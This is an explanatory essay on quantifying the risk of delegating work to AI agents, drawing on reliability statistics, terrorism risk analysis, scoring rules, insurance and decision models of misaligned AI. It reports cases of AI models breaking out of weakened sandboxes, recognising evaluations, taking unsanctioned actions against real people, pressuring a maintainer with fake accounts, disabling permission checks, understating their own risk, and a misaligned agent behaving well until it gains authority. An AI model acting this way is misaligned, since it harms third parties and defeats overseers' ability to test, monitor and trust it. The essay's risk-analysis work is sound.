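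The default probability of 0.1 is far too high for rare disasters but too low for some common errors. In the delegation experiment by Stojanovska and colleagues, orchestrators got 34% of questions about newer facts wrong.

### The rule of three

Records and tests can do better, but rare events need a lot of them. Suppose a delegate causes a certain harm with probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of at least one failure in n trials is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the formula that two NASA engineers use in Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The chance of a clean record is therefore (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

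(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

According to the *rule of three* in statistics, if n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the probability of failure is about 3/n. A principal therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to support an entry of 0.0001. If one failure occurs, the bound becomes about 4.7/n and the principal needs about 47,000 trials.

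A trial has to match the unit of the row's probability. The malicious-code row gives a probability of 0.0001 per month, which would take 30,000 clean months, or 2,500 years, to support. At twenty deployments a month, that is 0.000005 per deployment, which would take 600,000 clean deployments. The cheque-signer's probability is also hard to support. A company whose hundred signatories committed no detected fraud in ten years has 1,000 clean years of signing, which supports an upper bound of 0.3% a year. At $500,000 per fraud, the expected harm in that row could be as high as $1,500 a year instead of $50.

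The bound is deliberately higher than the best estimate. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance of failure on the next trial after n clean ones is 1/(n + 2). After 30,000 clean trials that is about 0.00003, a third of the bound, and 10,000 clean trials would be enough for a best estimate of 0.0001. A forecast of average losses should use the best estimate, but a gate that must not underestimate the risk should use something closer to the bound.

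### The limits of testing

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago because their targets were much stricter. Butler and Finelli consider flight software with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight. Software that just met this target would run for an average of about 1.1 million years before its first failure on one computer, or 114 years on 10,000 computers running in parallel.

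Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same conclusion by asking what a clean test should make someone believe. For an observer with no prior opinion, software that has run for a time t₀ without failing will survive a further time t with probability:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the software therefore has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. In one of their examples, the software must have an even chance of running a million hours without a failure, but the tester has time for only 1,000. The observer must then almost fully believe that the software meets this requirement before the test begins, because the test adds so little evidence.

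That belief could come from the developer's track record, but Littlewood and Strigini show that this is weak evidence too. If nine projects out of nine succeeded, the chance that the tenth succeeds is 10/11, which leaves a 9% chance of failure even if the tenth resembles the others. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in its current ones, alongside evidence from training and tests. But developers have released too few models for that experience alone to support a very small probability.

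Fixing the failures found in testing improves reliability less and less as testing goes on. In one military system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. This happens because the common faults show up early, leaving mostly rare ones to find. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so strictly speaking the count of clean trials starts again after each fix. The same applies when a provider replaces the model behind a delegate.

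AI agents have one advantage over flight computers. Butler and Finelli note an exception for systems that act rarely but run quickly in tests. For a program that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test, 16 days of testing could be enough to meet their one-in-a-billion target. The code deployer is such a system. If a test deployment takes a minute and a hundred copies run at once, 600,000 tests take 100 hours. At ten cents each, they cost $60,000, a lot to spend on a row worth $100 a month.

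Someone also has to check each result, and Butler and Finelli warn that this often takes longer than running the test. If an automatic checker catches only a share c of harmful outputs, n tests with no detected harm support an upper bound of 3/(cn) on the probability of harm. A checker that misses half of the harmful outputs therefore doubles the number of tests needed to reach the same bound.

Running more tests can't reveal the risk from kinds of tasks that the tests leave out. Suppose the tests omit a kind of task that makes up 1% of the deployer's real work, and the delegate does harm in 5% of those tasks. The true rate of harm is then at least 0.0005 per task, however many clean tests the deployer runs. A principal who knows nothing about the missing tasks must allow for harm in all of them, and so can justify an entry of 0.0001 only if the tests cover at least 99.99% of the real work.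 Littlewood and Strigini write that the same software can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and that nobody knew how to use results from one environment to predict reliability in another.

### Forecasting from a smaller sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test by estimating how likely each prompt is to produce the bad behaviour, which they call its *elicitation probability*. A single run shows only whether the model misbehaved. Two prompts that the model refuses nearly every time may have different elicitation probabilities, such as one in a million and one in ten thousand.

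The highest of these probabilities grow predictably as the number of prompts increases. If Q(n) is the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, then −log Q(n) shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time n grows tenfold.

| Riskiest prompt in | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7% | Forecast |

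The exponent falls by a third at each step, from 6 to 4 to 2.7 to 1.8. In practice Jones and colleagues fit a line through the ten riskiest prompts in the sample, so the forecast depends heavily on which ten those happen to be.

The method was tested on Claude models from 2024, mostly with requests for instructions for making dangerous substances. It used at most 1,000 prompts to forecast how likely the riskiest of up to 90,000 prompts was to produce a harmful output. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A risk budget instead needs the chance of at least one harmful output across all the prompts. Forecasts of that chance from 1,000 prompts were typically off by a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for a simpler statistical model.

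Errors of that size change which probability belongs in the expected-harm sum. If the true probability is equally likely to be twenty times higher or twenty times lower than a forecast of 0.0001, the sum should use the average of the two, which is about 0.001, or ten times the forecast. The same correction applies to any estimate given as a wide range and then rounded to the middle.

Jones and colleagues also looked at misaligned choices, such as an assistant preferring an option that gives it more power. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in different jobs and asked the model multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of how often the instructions would lead to a misaligned answer were off by a factor of about 11. They acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended work. The deployments they studied were at most a thousand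 times larger than the test and used prompts from the same source. Extrapolation therefore reduces the number of trials a principal needs, but the trials still have to resemble the real work.

### When the delegate recognises the test

A test can copy the real work closely and still fail to represent it if the delegate can tell the difference. This matters for recent results on Claude Mythos 5.2. When Anthropic tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, it used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to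 AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

These are different tests, but suppose the model was equally suspicious in both. Let a be its rate of misbehaviour when it suspects a test and b the rate when it doesn't:

0.031 = 0.96a + 0.04b

The value of b could be anywhere from zero, if all the misbehaviour came from suspicious runs, to 77.5%, if all of it came from the other 4%. Neither extreme is likely, but the overall rate of 3.1% is consistent with both. The 3.1% is also a poor estimate of the deployed rate because the sandbox was weakened on purpose, which most companies would not do. That makes the figure too high for ordinary use, while good behaviour under suspicion would make it too low.

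A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the exercise in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend counting such behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

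Nine out of 43 is 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 36%. That estimate is usable for the same model doing the same task with open internet access and safeguards switched off, but it is of little use for an agent that pays invoices.

Ideally, a principal would know how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour, and in which direction. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos 5.2 hardly addresses this. Anthropic examined the model's internal states and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. These percentages don't show whether the awareness made the model's choices safer or more reckless.

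Records of real use avoid some of these problems. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that a group of unwanted actions, including starting subagents with permission checks disabled, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single response from the model, so this rate doesn't show that the research assistant meets the 0.0001 it needs. A busy agent that produces 10,000 completions a month could take such an action nearly once a month. The figure also includes only the actions that monitoring caught. A delegate's own reports can't fill that gap, since a delegate that hides its actions may also leave them out of its reports.

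### What experts can estimate

When tests and records run out, someone has to use judgement. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, advises using experts only for the parts of a problem where they have real experience, then combining the parts with the rule for joint probabilities:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

For example, malicious code reaches customers only if the deployer writes it, the verifier passes it and an engineer's review misses it. If the probabilities of these steps are at most 1%, 10% and 10%, the combined probability is at most 0.0001 per deployment. About 300 clean deployments support the 1% bound, and 30 malicious samples for the verifier and 30 for the engineer, all caught, support the two 10% bounds. This takes about 360 trials, instead of the 30,000 needed to test the combined probability directly. The confidence that all three bounds hold is at least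 85%.

The saving depends on how often the engineer misses code that has already fooled the verifier. Such code is probably harder than average to recognise, so the engineer might miss half of it, which raises the result to 0.0005. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same effect in programs that separate teams wrote for the same job. An input that makes one program fail is likely to be difficult, so the others are more likely to fail on it too. The engineer's 30 samples should therefore be ones that the verifier has already passed.

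A single expert can be biased or unaware of gaps in their own knowledge, so Paté-Cornell recommends consulting several. The *Delphi method* is one structured way to do this. Experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, then revise their own. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* used this method with 272 experts and 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of the 24, the average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was at least 10%, assuming that organisations add no further safeguards. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

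A principal can't put the survey's numbers straight into a table of harm modes. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, but that is the risk for the whole world, and the survey doesn't estimate how much one more payments agent adds to it. The damage column would have to mix deaths, dollars and lost freedoms. The risks also overlap, since a cyberattack may result from dangerous capabilities, which have their own entry. If each of the 18 risks had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if they were independent and 10% if they always happened together. An average also hides disagreement, because it would be 10% if every expert said 10%, but also if a fifth of them said 50% and the rest said zero.

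The survey is more useful for decisions that depend on the ranking and rough size of the risks. A company can check its list of harm modes against the 24 risks for omissions. A government whose losses would include those of the whole economy can use the figures as a starting point and compare the two scenarios to see where safeguards are expected to help least. For events with no record, experts have little more evidence than anyone else.

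### What belongs in the damage column

An event's probability and its damage need separate evidence. In the worst run of the UK incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that the incident caused no real-world harm, so averaging the observed damage would give an estimate of zero. A better estimate multiplies the chance that a maintainer accepts the code by the cost if it spreads. If the chance is 1% and the cost is $1 million, each attempt has an expected harm of $10,000. Paté-Cornell illustrates the general point with BP's 2010 disaster in the Gulf of Mexico, where several near misses came before the blowout and the crew was hopeful because no catastrophe had happened yet.

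Replacement cost is the easiest part of the damage to estimate, and often the smallest. It also depends on what else survives, as with the two copies of the customer records. For many failures, the damage depends more on how long they go unnoticed. Suppose the deployer's $20,000 outage consists of $2,000 for repairs and $1,500 in lost sales for each of twelve hours, ten to notice the problem and two to fix it. If an alarm cuts the ten hours to one, the damage falls to $6,500. At a 5% monthly probability, the alarm saves an average of $675 a month, more than testing that catches half of all bugs would save.

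The estimate should use the average delay, which can be far from the typical one. If the company notices 90% of outages after one hour and the other 10% after 91 hours, the average delay is ten hours. When damage accelerates, even the average delay gives too low an estimate. Suppose an agent enters a wrong record, and other systems copy it so that the number of wrong records doubles every day. If the company finds half of such errors after one day and half after nine, it has an average of 257 records to correct per error. Calculating from the average delay of five days would give only 32.

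Reversibility depends on the cause as well as the action. A supplier who receives $50,000 by mistake will usually return it, but a thief will not. If the company recovers 90% of accidental payments and none of the stolen ones, a $50,000 transfer costs it $5,000 on average if accidental and $50,000 if stolen. Accidents and defection therefore need separate damage figures as well as separate probabilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* likewise assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately.

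Some of the damage falls on people outside the company. The experts in the MIT survey judged AI users and the public most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governments most responsible for dealing with them. A principal that counts as damage only the compensation it expects to pay will leave out much of the harm.

Harms without a market price are the hardest to enter in a risk budget. Suppose an agent in a hospital has a 0.1% monthly chance of exposing the records of 2,000 patients, or two patients a month on average. At $100 per patient, the expected harm is $200 a month. At $5,000, it is $10,000, five times a budget of $2,000. The expected harm equals the budget at $1,000 per patient, so instead of picking an exact price, the hospital only has to decide whether exposing someone's medical history is worse than losing $1,000. If it refuses to make that comparison, it can set a separate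 limit on the expected number of patients exposed. This agent would exceed a limit of one a month.

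## When delegates respond to the accounting

Changing how risk is accounted for can change what a delegate does, because the delegate may know which of its actions the principal watches, how much of the risk budget each action uses, and what it would gain from a lower estimate. Engineers, by contrast, can estimate how often a pump fails without affecting how often it fails.

The effect is clearest with a delegate that would cause harm on purpose. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of defecting this year. If it defects, it could either wipe a database, at a cost of $1 million, or send $0.9 million in fraudulent payments. A principal who doesn't know which it would choose might split the probability evenly between the two.

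| Expected harm | Database | Payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | $500 | $450 | $950 |
| Agent picks the larger damage | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Same agent, database protected | $0 | $900 | $900 |

From the even split, the principal would expect to save $500 by protecting the database. The actual saving is $100, because the agent sends the payments instead. The original total of $950 was nearly right, but a row doesn't show how much the principal would save by closing that route. If the delegate always picks the most damaging route, then:

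expected harm = probability of defection × largest damage still available

Expected harms still add up, but the principal has to re-estimate every row after changing the delegate's options. Otherwise, the principal can use the table and still spend money badly. Suppose closing each route costs $480. Under the even split, only the database route appears worth closing, but closing it alone saves just $100. Closing both would cost $960 and save $1,000.

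The table can also underestimate a safeguard's value. If protecting the database deterred enough defection to cut its probability to 0.04%, expected harm would drop to $360, a saving of $640. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) describes both errors in counterterrorism. Analysts overstate a defence's value if they ignore attackers who switch targets, and understate it if they ignore attackers who give up.

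A principal who can watch only one route at a time should choose which one at random. Always watching the database leaves $900 of expected harm from the payments route. Watching the database on a random 53% of days and payments on the other 47% reduces the expected harm to about $474, whichever route the agent picks. This assumes that watching always prevents the harm and that the agent can't tell which route is under watch.

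### The dispute over terrorism risk

After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted a formula much like a row in a table of harm modes: risk equals threat (the probability of an attack) times vulnerability (the probability that it succeeds) times consequence (the damage). Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argued that the formula ignores correlations between the three terms, produces risks that cannot be summed, and cannot show how best to divide spending on defence. He recommended working out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then choosing the defence that gives the best result once the attacker has responded.

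Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, add that an estimate can make itself wrong or right if the attacker knows it. If experts rank five attacks by likelihood and the attacker always picks the third, the two ranked highest never happen. If the attacker instead picks whichever attack the experts think most likely to succeed, any ranking comes true, even a random one. An AI agent with access to company files might similarly read its own risk table.

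Keeping the table secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker may learn things the defender doesn't know. In another of their examples, an attack has a 30% chance of success at one port and 60% at a second, and would kill a million people if it succeeded at either. The defender can cut the deaths at one port to 100,000, or at both ports to 200,000. Since the second port looks like the better target, the obvious plan is to defend only that one.

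But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether the second attack would work, and will switch to the first port if it wouldn't. Defending only the second port then saves an average of 540,000 lives, while splitting the defence saves 576,000. An agent that can test a safeguard before acting has the same advantage as this attacker.

An attacker who can research both ports attempts fewer attacks but succeeds more often. With full information, the attacker attempts an attack 72% of the time and always succeeds, whereas an attacker with no new information succeeds 60% of the time. Brown and Cox say the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both ports, because some attacks then never happen, but this is true only of the risk of an attempt.

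Records of past incidents can mislead for a related reason. In this example, the defender knows only the totals, while the attackers know which of them are experts.

| Success rate | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Expert attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Experts and non-experts both succeed more often with attack B. Attack A looks four times as likely to succeed only because experts nearly always chose it. If the defender blocks A and the experts switch to B, the experts' success rate rises from 50% to 91%. A company whose most capable agents all work on one system could misread its incident log in the same way.

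Ezell and four colleagues defended the formula in 2010, arguing that expected damage is "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk" and that all probabilities, whether about terrorists or machines, depend on what the analyst knows. Ezell later replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that other methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have, and that one small counterexample can disprove a general claim.

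The National Research Council found the three-part framework suitable for organising information, but did not find the department's methods adequate for decisions about terrorism. It also acknowledged that full game-theoretic models could not yet handle realistic problems. A compromise is to keep the formula but let the threat term change. *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007) does this by letting the likelihood of each attack shift as attackers respond to security spending. A principal has an easier job than a counterterrorism agency because it decides which systems its delegates can reach. It can list the routes left open after each change and assume that a defecting delegate takes the most damaging one.

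### Getting an honest estimate

A delegate may know its own risk better than the principal does, but it has a reason to understate that risk if it wants a larger mandate. Suppose each task carries a 0.1% chance of a $1 million loss, and the monthly budget is $2,000. A delegate that reports the risk honestly uses $1,000 of the budget per task and gets two tasks. A delegate that reports 0.01% gets twenty tasks, with a true expected harm of $20,000.

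*Proper scoring rules* penalise forecasts so that a delegate that cares only about its score does best by reporting what it believes. The simplest is the quadratic rule. If the delegate reports probability p, the penalty is (1 − p)² when the harm occurs and p² when it doesn't. With a true probability of q, the average penalty is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The delegate can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when p equals q.

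For rare events, however, lying barely raises the average penalty. Reporting 0.01% instead of 0.1% adds 0.0009², or less than one millionth of a point. If the lie is worth $50 to the delegate, a point has to cost about $62 million to cancel the gain, and an honest delegate would owe nearly that much whenever the harm occurred.

Even then, the delegate would not report the full 0.1%. The penalty grows with the square of the understatement, so small understatements carry disproportionately small penalties. If the gain is proportional to the understatement, the delegate does best by reporting 0.055%. Scoring rules produce exactly honest reports only when the delegate has nothing else to gain from the number it reports.

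The logarithmic rule is stricter, with a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the delegate gave to what happened. The same lie raises the average penalty by 0.0014 points, so charging about $36,000 per point cancels the $50 gain. But even an honest delegate would owe about $246,000 when the harm occurred, and the liar would owe about $328,000.

The lie also takes a long time to show. After 100 tasks, there is a 90% chance that nothing has gone wrong, in which case the liar has a better score than an honest delegate under either rule. After 1,000 tasks, the chance is still 37%.

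Scoring works much better for common events. Reporting 10% for a bug that occurs 20% of the time loses a delegate 0.01 points on average under the quadratic rule, over 12,000 times as much as the lie about the rare loss. A principal can therefore score a delegate's forecasts of ordinary bugs and failed tests. This should improve estimates of accidents, but a delegate could forecast its bugs honestly and still hide an intention to defect.

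### Steady gains that hide a large loss

A delegate can also make its record look good by trading frequent small losses for a rare large one. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) proves that a fund manager with no skill can use this method to copy a skilled manager's results for years without knowing how that manager gets them.

Suppose the skilled manager beats safe bonds by 10% every year. An unskilled manager with a $100 million fund does the following:

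1. He sells contracts that will pay their buyers a total of $110 million if the stock market is below a certain level on a certain day.
2. He chooses the level so that the contracts sell for $10 million, which means the chance of having to pay is at most about 9.1%.
3. He now has $110 million, exactly enough to pay the buyers if he has to.
4. If the market stays above the level, he keeps the $110 million and reports a 10% gain. Otherwise, the fund loses everything.

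A 90.9% chance of $110 million is worth $100 million on average, and the unskilled manager invests the rest of the year in the same bonds as everyone else, so he adds no expected value. He still has at least a 38.6% chance of matching the skilled manager for ten years in a row. Under the usual fees of 2% of the fund plus 20% of excess gains, he can expect to earn more than $40 million over the decade, over half of what the skilled manager would earn.

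Paying the bonus only after ten years reduces the incentive but doesn't remove it. Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, put the expected bonus at $43.3 million, but the manager receives that only if the fund survives. Given the 38.6% chance of survival, the expected bonus is about $16.7 million, on top of the yearly management fees. Foster and Young likewise conclude that postponed bonuses and clawbacks will not eliminate the problem.

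More surprisingly, a deposit doesn't help either. Suppose each manager has to put $10 million in escrow for ten years and loses it if the fund collapses. The unskilled manager has a 61.4% chance of losing the deposit, so he needs a fee of at least $15.9 million if he succeeds. The skilled manager won't lose the deposit, but he could have earned an extra $15.9 million by investing it himself. Any deposit large enough to deter the unskilled manager also deters the skilled one.

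A good fund manager can earn more than a bad one on any money, including the deposit, which makes deposits less useful for telling the two apart. A good courier can't earn more on $10,000 than a bad one, so a deposit costs the bad courier more and can separate the two. Deposits should therefore work better for most delegates than for fund managers, if the delegates can afford them.

This kind of hidden loss can occur in almost any job. Suppose a contractor skips backups, which saves $500 a month but creates a 0.1% monthly chance of losing $1 million. Each month, the company gains $500 and takes on $1,000 of expected harm. After three years, there is a 96% chance that nothing has gone wrong and the contractor just looks cheaper than its rivals. Foster and Young point out that it makes little difference to investors whether a manager who takes such risks is a fraud or has fooled himself. A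 company that keeps the delegates with the best yearly results can select for hidden losses even if every delegate is honest.

More years of good results are weak evidence that the delegate isn't using this strategy. The principal has to look at how the delegate gets its results, for example by checking that the backups exist and can be restored.

### Insurance and carelessness

Insurance can protect a principal from a ruinous loss, but it can also make the loss more likely. In *The Insurer's Dilemma*, a fictional example in Gooen's framework, Alice wants cover for harm caused by a financial analyst she plans to hire. Her expected loss is $20,000 a year, and the insurer, Diana, agrees to pay 60% of any loss.

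| Part of the premium | Amount |
|---|---|
| 60% of the expected loss | $12,000 |
| Extra for *moral hazard* (30%) | $3,600 |
| Administration | $1,000 |
| Total | $16,600 |

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else pays for the damage. The 30% is equivalent to assuming that Alice's expected loss will rise to $26,000, of which Diana would pay $15,600 and Alice $10,400. This brings Alice's total expected cost to $27,000.

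The increase doesn't require Alice to be reckless. Suppose a yearly review of the analyst's work costs $3,000 and prevents $6,000 of expected harm. Without insurance, Alice would pay for it. With 60% cover, the review saves her only $2,400, so she drops it. If she could prove to Diana that she was keeping the review, the premium would fall to $13,000. Her total cost, including the review and $8,000 of uninsured losses, would be $24,000. Letting Diana check is therefore worth up to $3,000 a year to Alice, which fits the story's advice that more monitoring should allow more cover.

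A risk budget can hide this effect if it counts only the losses Alice pays herself. Insurance then appears to cut her expected harm from $20,000 to $10,400, although the total has risen to $26,000. She should keep the full figure in her table of harm modes and record the insurance payments separately.

Brown and Cox describe a real case, the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. It protects infrastructure owners from losses after an attack, which gives them less reason to make their systems more resilient. Brown and Cox argue that this may also attract attackers, because it leaves more targets vulnerable.

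Insurers also face *adverse selection*, in which the people most likely to need cover are the most likely to buy it. In the story, 12% of Diana's clients have an incident, compared with 5% in the industry as a whole. Raising the price can make this worse. Suppose half the clients have expected losses of $10,000 and the rest have $30,000, and nobody will pay more than one and a half times their expected loss. A price of $20,000 would cover the average loss, but the safer clients won't pay more than $15,000, so they leave and the insurer has to raise the price to $30,000. An insurer that can tell the two groups apart can avoid this by charging them different prices.

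Insurers have long covered theft and fraud by employees. *Fidelity Insurance*, another page of Gooen's framework, puts typical annual premiums at 0.3% to 2% of the amount covered, with large discounts for controls such as requiring two signatures, but it gives few sources for its figures. It also describes the same kind of switching as in the database example. It says that tighter controls on cash pushed fraud into procurement, travel expenses and invented suppliers, and that insurers responded by requiring controls across the whole business.

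The page suggests using premiums as market prices for defection. If $1 million of cover for Bob costs $5,000 a year, his expected theft would be about $5,000 a year. This is a rough guide at best, because the premium includes the insurer's expenses, leaves out losses the policy excludes, and reflects the average employee in similar jobs rather than Bob.

Employee theft is insurable partly because thefts at different companies are mostly unrelated. Losses caused by AI agents that share a model may not be. An insurer with 1,000 clients, each with a 0.5% yearly chance of a $1 million loss, can expect about five claims a year. If a tenth of that probability comes from a fault that would affect every client at once because they all use the same model, there is a 0.05% chance each year of 1,000 claims totaling $1 billion. Expected losses are still $5 million a year, but an insurer that charged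 only a little more than that could not cover the $1 billion. It would have to hold far more capital, limit its payouts or exclude the shared fault from coverage.

None of these arrangements deters a delegate that doesn't care who pays. As Diana realises in the story, insurance against a malicious delegate only changes who bears the loss.

### Delegates that cannot pay

Making a delegate liable for damage may not prevent moral hazard, because the delegate can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a contractor with $50,000 in assets has a 1% chance of causing a $1 million loss, and could reduce that chance to 0.2% by spending $2,000 on precautions. The precautions would prevent $8,000 of expected harm but save the contractor only $400 (0.8% of $50,000), so it has no financial reason to take them. It would need at least $250,000 in assets for liability to make them worthwhile.

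The principal could require the contractor to carry full insurance. Before expenses, an insurer that can verify the precautions would charge about $2,000 with them and $10,000 without, so the contractor would take them. If the insurer can't verify them, it has to charge everyone for the higher risk.

An AI agent owns nothing, so liability has to fall on the company that supplies or runs it. Ability to pay also limits liability in chains of delegates. Tomašev and colleagues would make each delegate liable for the failures of its sub-delegates, but a small firm that accepts full liability for a $10 million loss may be able to pay only a fraction of it. The principal should subtract from its expected harm only what it could recover.

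### Two models of delegating to a misaligned AI

If a delegate might be working against the principal, the principal also has to decide whether to use it at all. Two papers from 2026 model this choice for AI systems that may be *misaligned*, meaning their goals differ from the principal's.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* assumes that the principal and the agent each choose the option with the highest expected value, given their own beliefs and goals. The agent is certain of its own beliefs and goals, but the principal is unsure of them. The paper first considers when she should let the agent make every decision. If they have the same goals, she should do so only if she trusts its expectations completely. This means that whenever she learns that the agent expects a bet to pay at least some amount, she must expect at least that amount too.

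If their goals may differ, the main theorem sets a similarly strict condition. Whenever she would strictly prefer one action to another after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent must prefer it too. The condition is so strict because the theorem covers every possible decision, including a choice between any two actions on which they disagree.

Delegating a narrower set of decisions requires much less. Suppose a forecaster says 60% on days when it will certainly rain and 40% on days when it certainly won't, while the principal, who doesn't hear the forecasts, always thinks the chance is 50%. Whatever the price of a bet on rain, she does at least as well by letting the forecaster decide whether to take it, and at some prices she does better. But if she heard the 60% forecast, she would know it was going to rain and would pay 90 cents for a bet that returns a dollar,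 which the forecaster would refuse.

An agent with more *reach*, meaning access to better opportunities, can be worth using even if it is no wiser than the principal. In one example, Alice faces one of three gambles at random and earns 0.67 on average by accepting the good ones. Bob has the same beliefs and goals but could also face two gambles that never lose, so he would earn her 1.90 on average. If he charged her a fee, a simple form of misalignment, she would still gain as long as it was below 1.23.

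The paper's score suggests a higher limit of 1.46. The score adds the losses from wrong choices and subtracts the gains from right ones, so it counts a rejected winning gamble twice, once as a loss and once as a missing gain. A fee of 1.40 would be below this limit but would still leave Alice worse off.

The paper also draws the wrong conclusion from another example. Alice can open a box that pays −$400, $25, $100 or $225 with equal probability. Bob learns one amount that isn't in the box, decides whether to open it, and charges $50. According to the paper, Alice should hire him. But Bob's information is useful only when it rules out the $400 loss, and even with perfect alignment it would be worth just $29 on average. The general argument for reach still holds despite these errors, but a principal should compare expected payoffs after fees instead of using the score.

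*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) assumes that the AI either shares the principal's goal completely or tries to do as much damage as it can. The principal must decide who receives a treatment that helps some people and harms others. A helpful treatment counts as +1, a harmful one as −1 and no treatment as 0. She knows what share of each group would benefit, but only the AI can tell which individuals would. Her main safeguard is to fix how many people in each group receive treatment.

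Suppose 30 people in a group of 100 would benefit. Without the AI, the principal's best choice is to treat nobody, for a score of 0. If she has the AI choose 30 people, an aligned AI scores +30 and a misaligned one −30. If she didn't fix the number, a misaligned AI could treat all 70 people who would be harmed. If 70 people would benefit, treating everyone scores 40. Letting the AI choose 70 people scores 70 if it is aligned and 10 if it isn't, so the principal again stands to gain or lose 30.

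Fudenberg and Liang prove that this holds for every group when the AI's information could be fully decisive. The principal should therefore rely on the AI if she puts more weight on the best case than on the worst, and ignore it otherwise. These weights express her attitude to uncertainty, but they work like probabilities of alignment and misalignment.

She can improve the odds by limiting the AI's information. For the group in which 30% would benefit, suppose she supplies only data that could never show that anyone's chance of benefiting is below 20%. Under the model, she then treats 12.5 people per 100. An aligned AI can gain at most 12.5, while a misaligned one can lose at most 7.5, because even the worst candidates have some chance of benefiting. Relying on the AI is now worthwhile with up to 62.5% of the weight on the worst case, instead of 50%, but the possible gain is less than half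 as large.

Fudenberg and Liang show that, with the best choice of data, the principal should rely on the AI first in groups where about half would benefit. Their example is a hospital with three age groups. The limits in the last column follow from the model's payoffs.

| Age group | Share who would benefit | Most weight on the worst case at which the AI is still worth using |
|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 52% | 96% |
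| 40–75 | 70% | 71% |
| Over 75 | 10% | 56% |

The hospital can tolerate so much suspicion in the youngest group because a bad choice there does little damage. Treating a random person in that group helps only slightly more often than it harms. But near the 96% limit, the data would have to be almost useless, so the AI could contribute very little.

The results depend on harm and benefit being the same size. They would change if a harmful action did 100 times as much damage as a helpful one did good. In a group where 30% would benefit, an unrestricted AI would then be worth using only if the weight on the worst case were below 1/101, or about 1%. A company that lets an agent make routine payments could easily be in that position, since each correct payment earns a little and one fraudulent payment can cost a great deal. Lowering the maximum payment would raise the acceptable chance of misalignment.

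Both models also treat delegation as a one-off choice, and Fudenberg and Liang leave repeated decisions for future work. In practice, principals usually give more authority to delegates that have done well. A misaligned AI that expected this could behave perfectly, with a record that looked the same as an aligned AI's, until it had enough authority to do serious damage.

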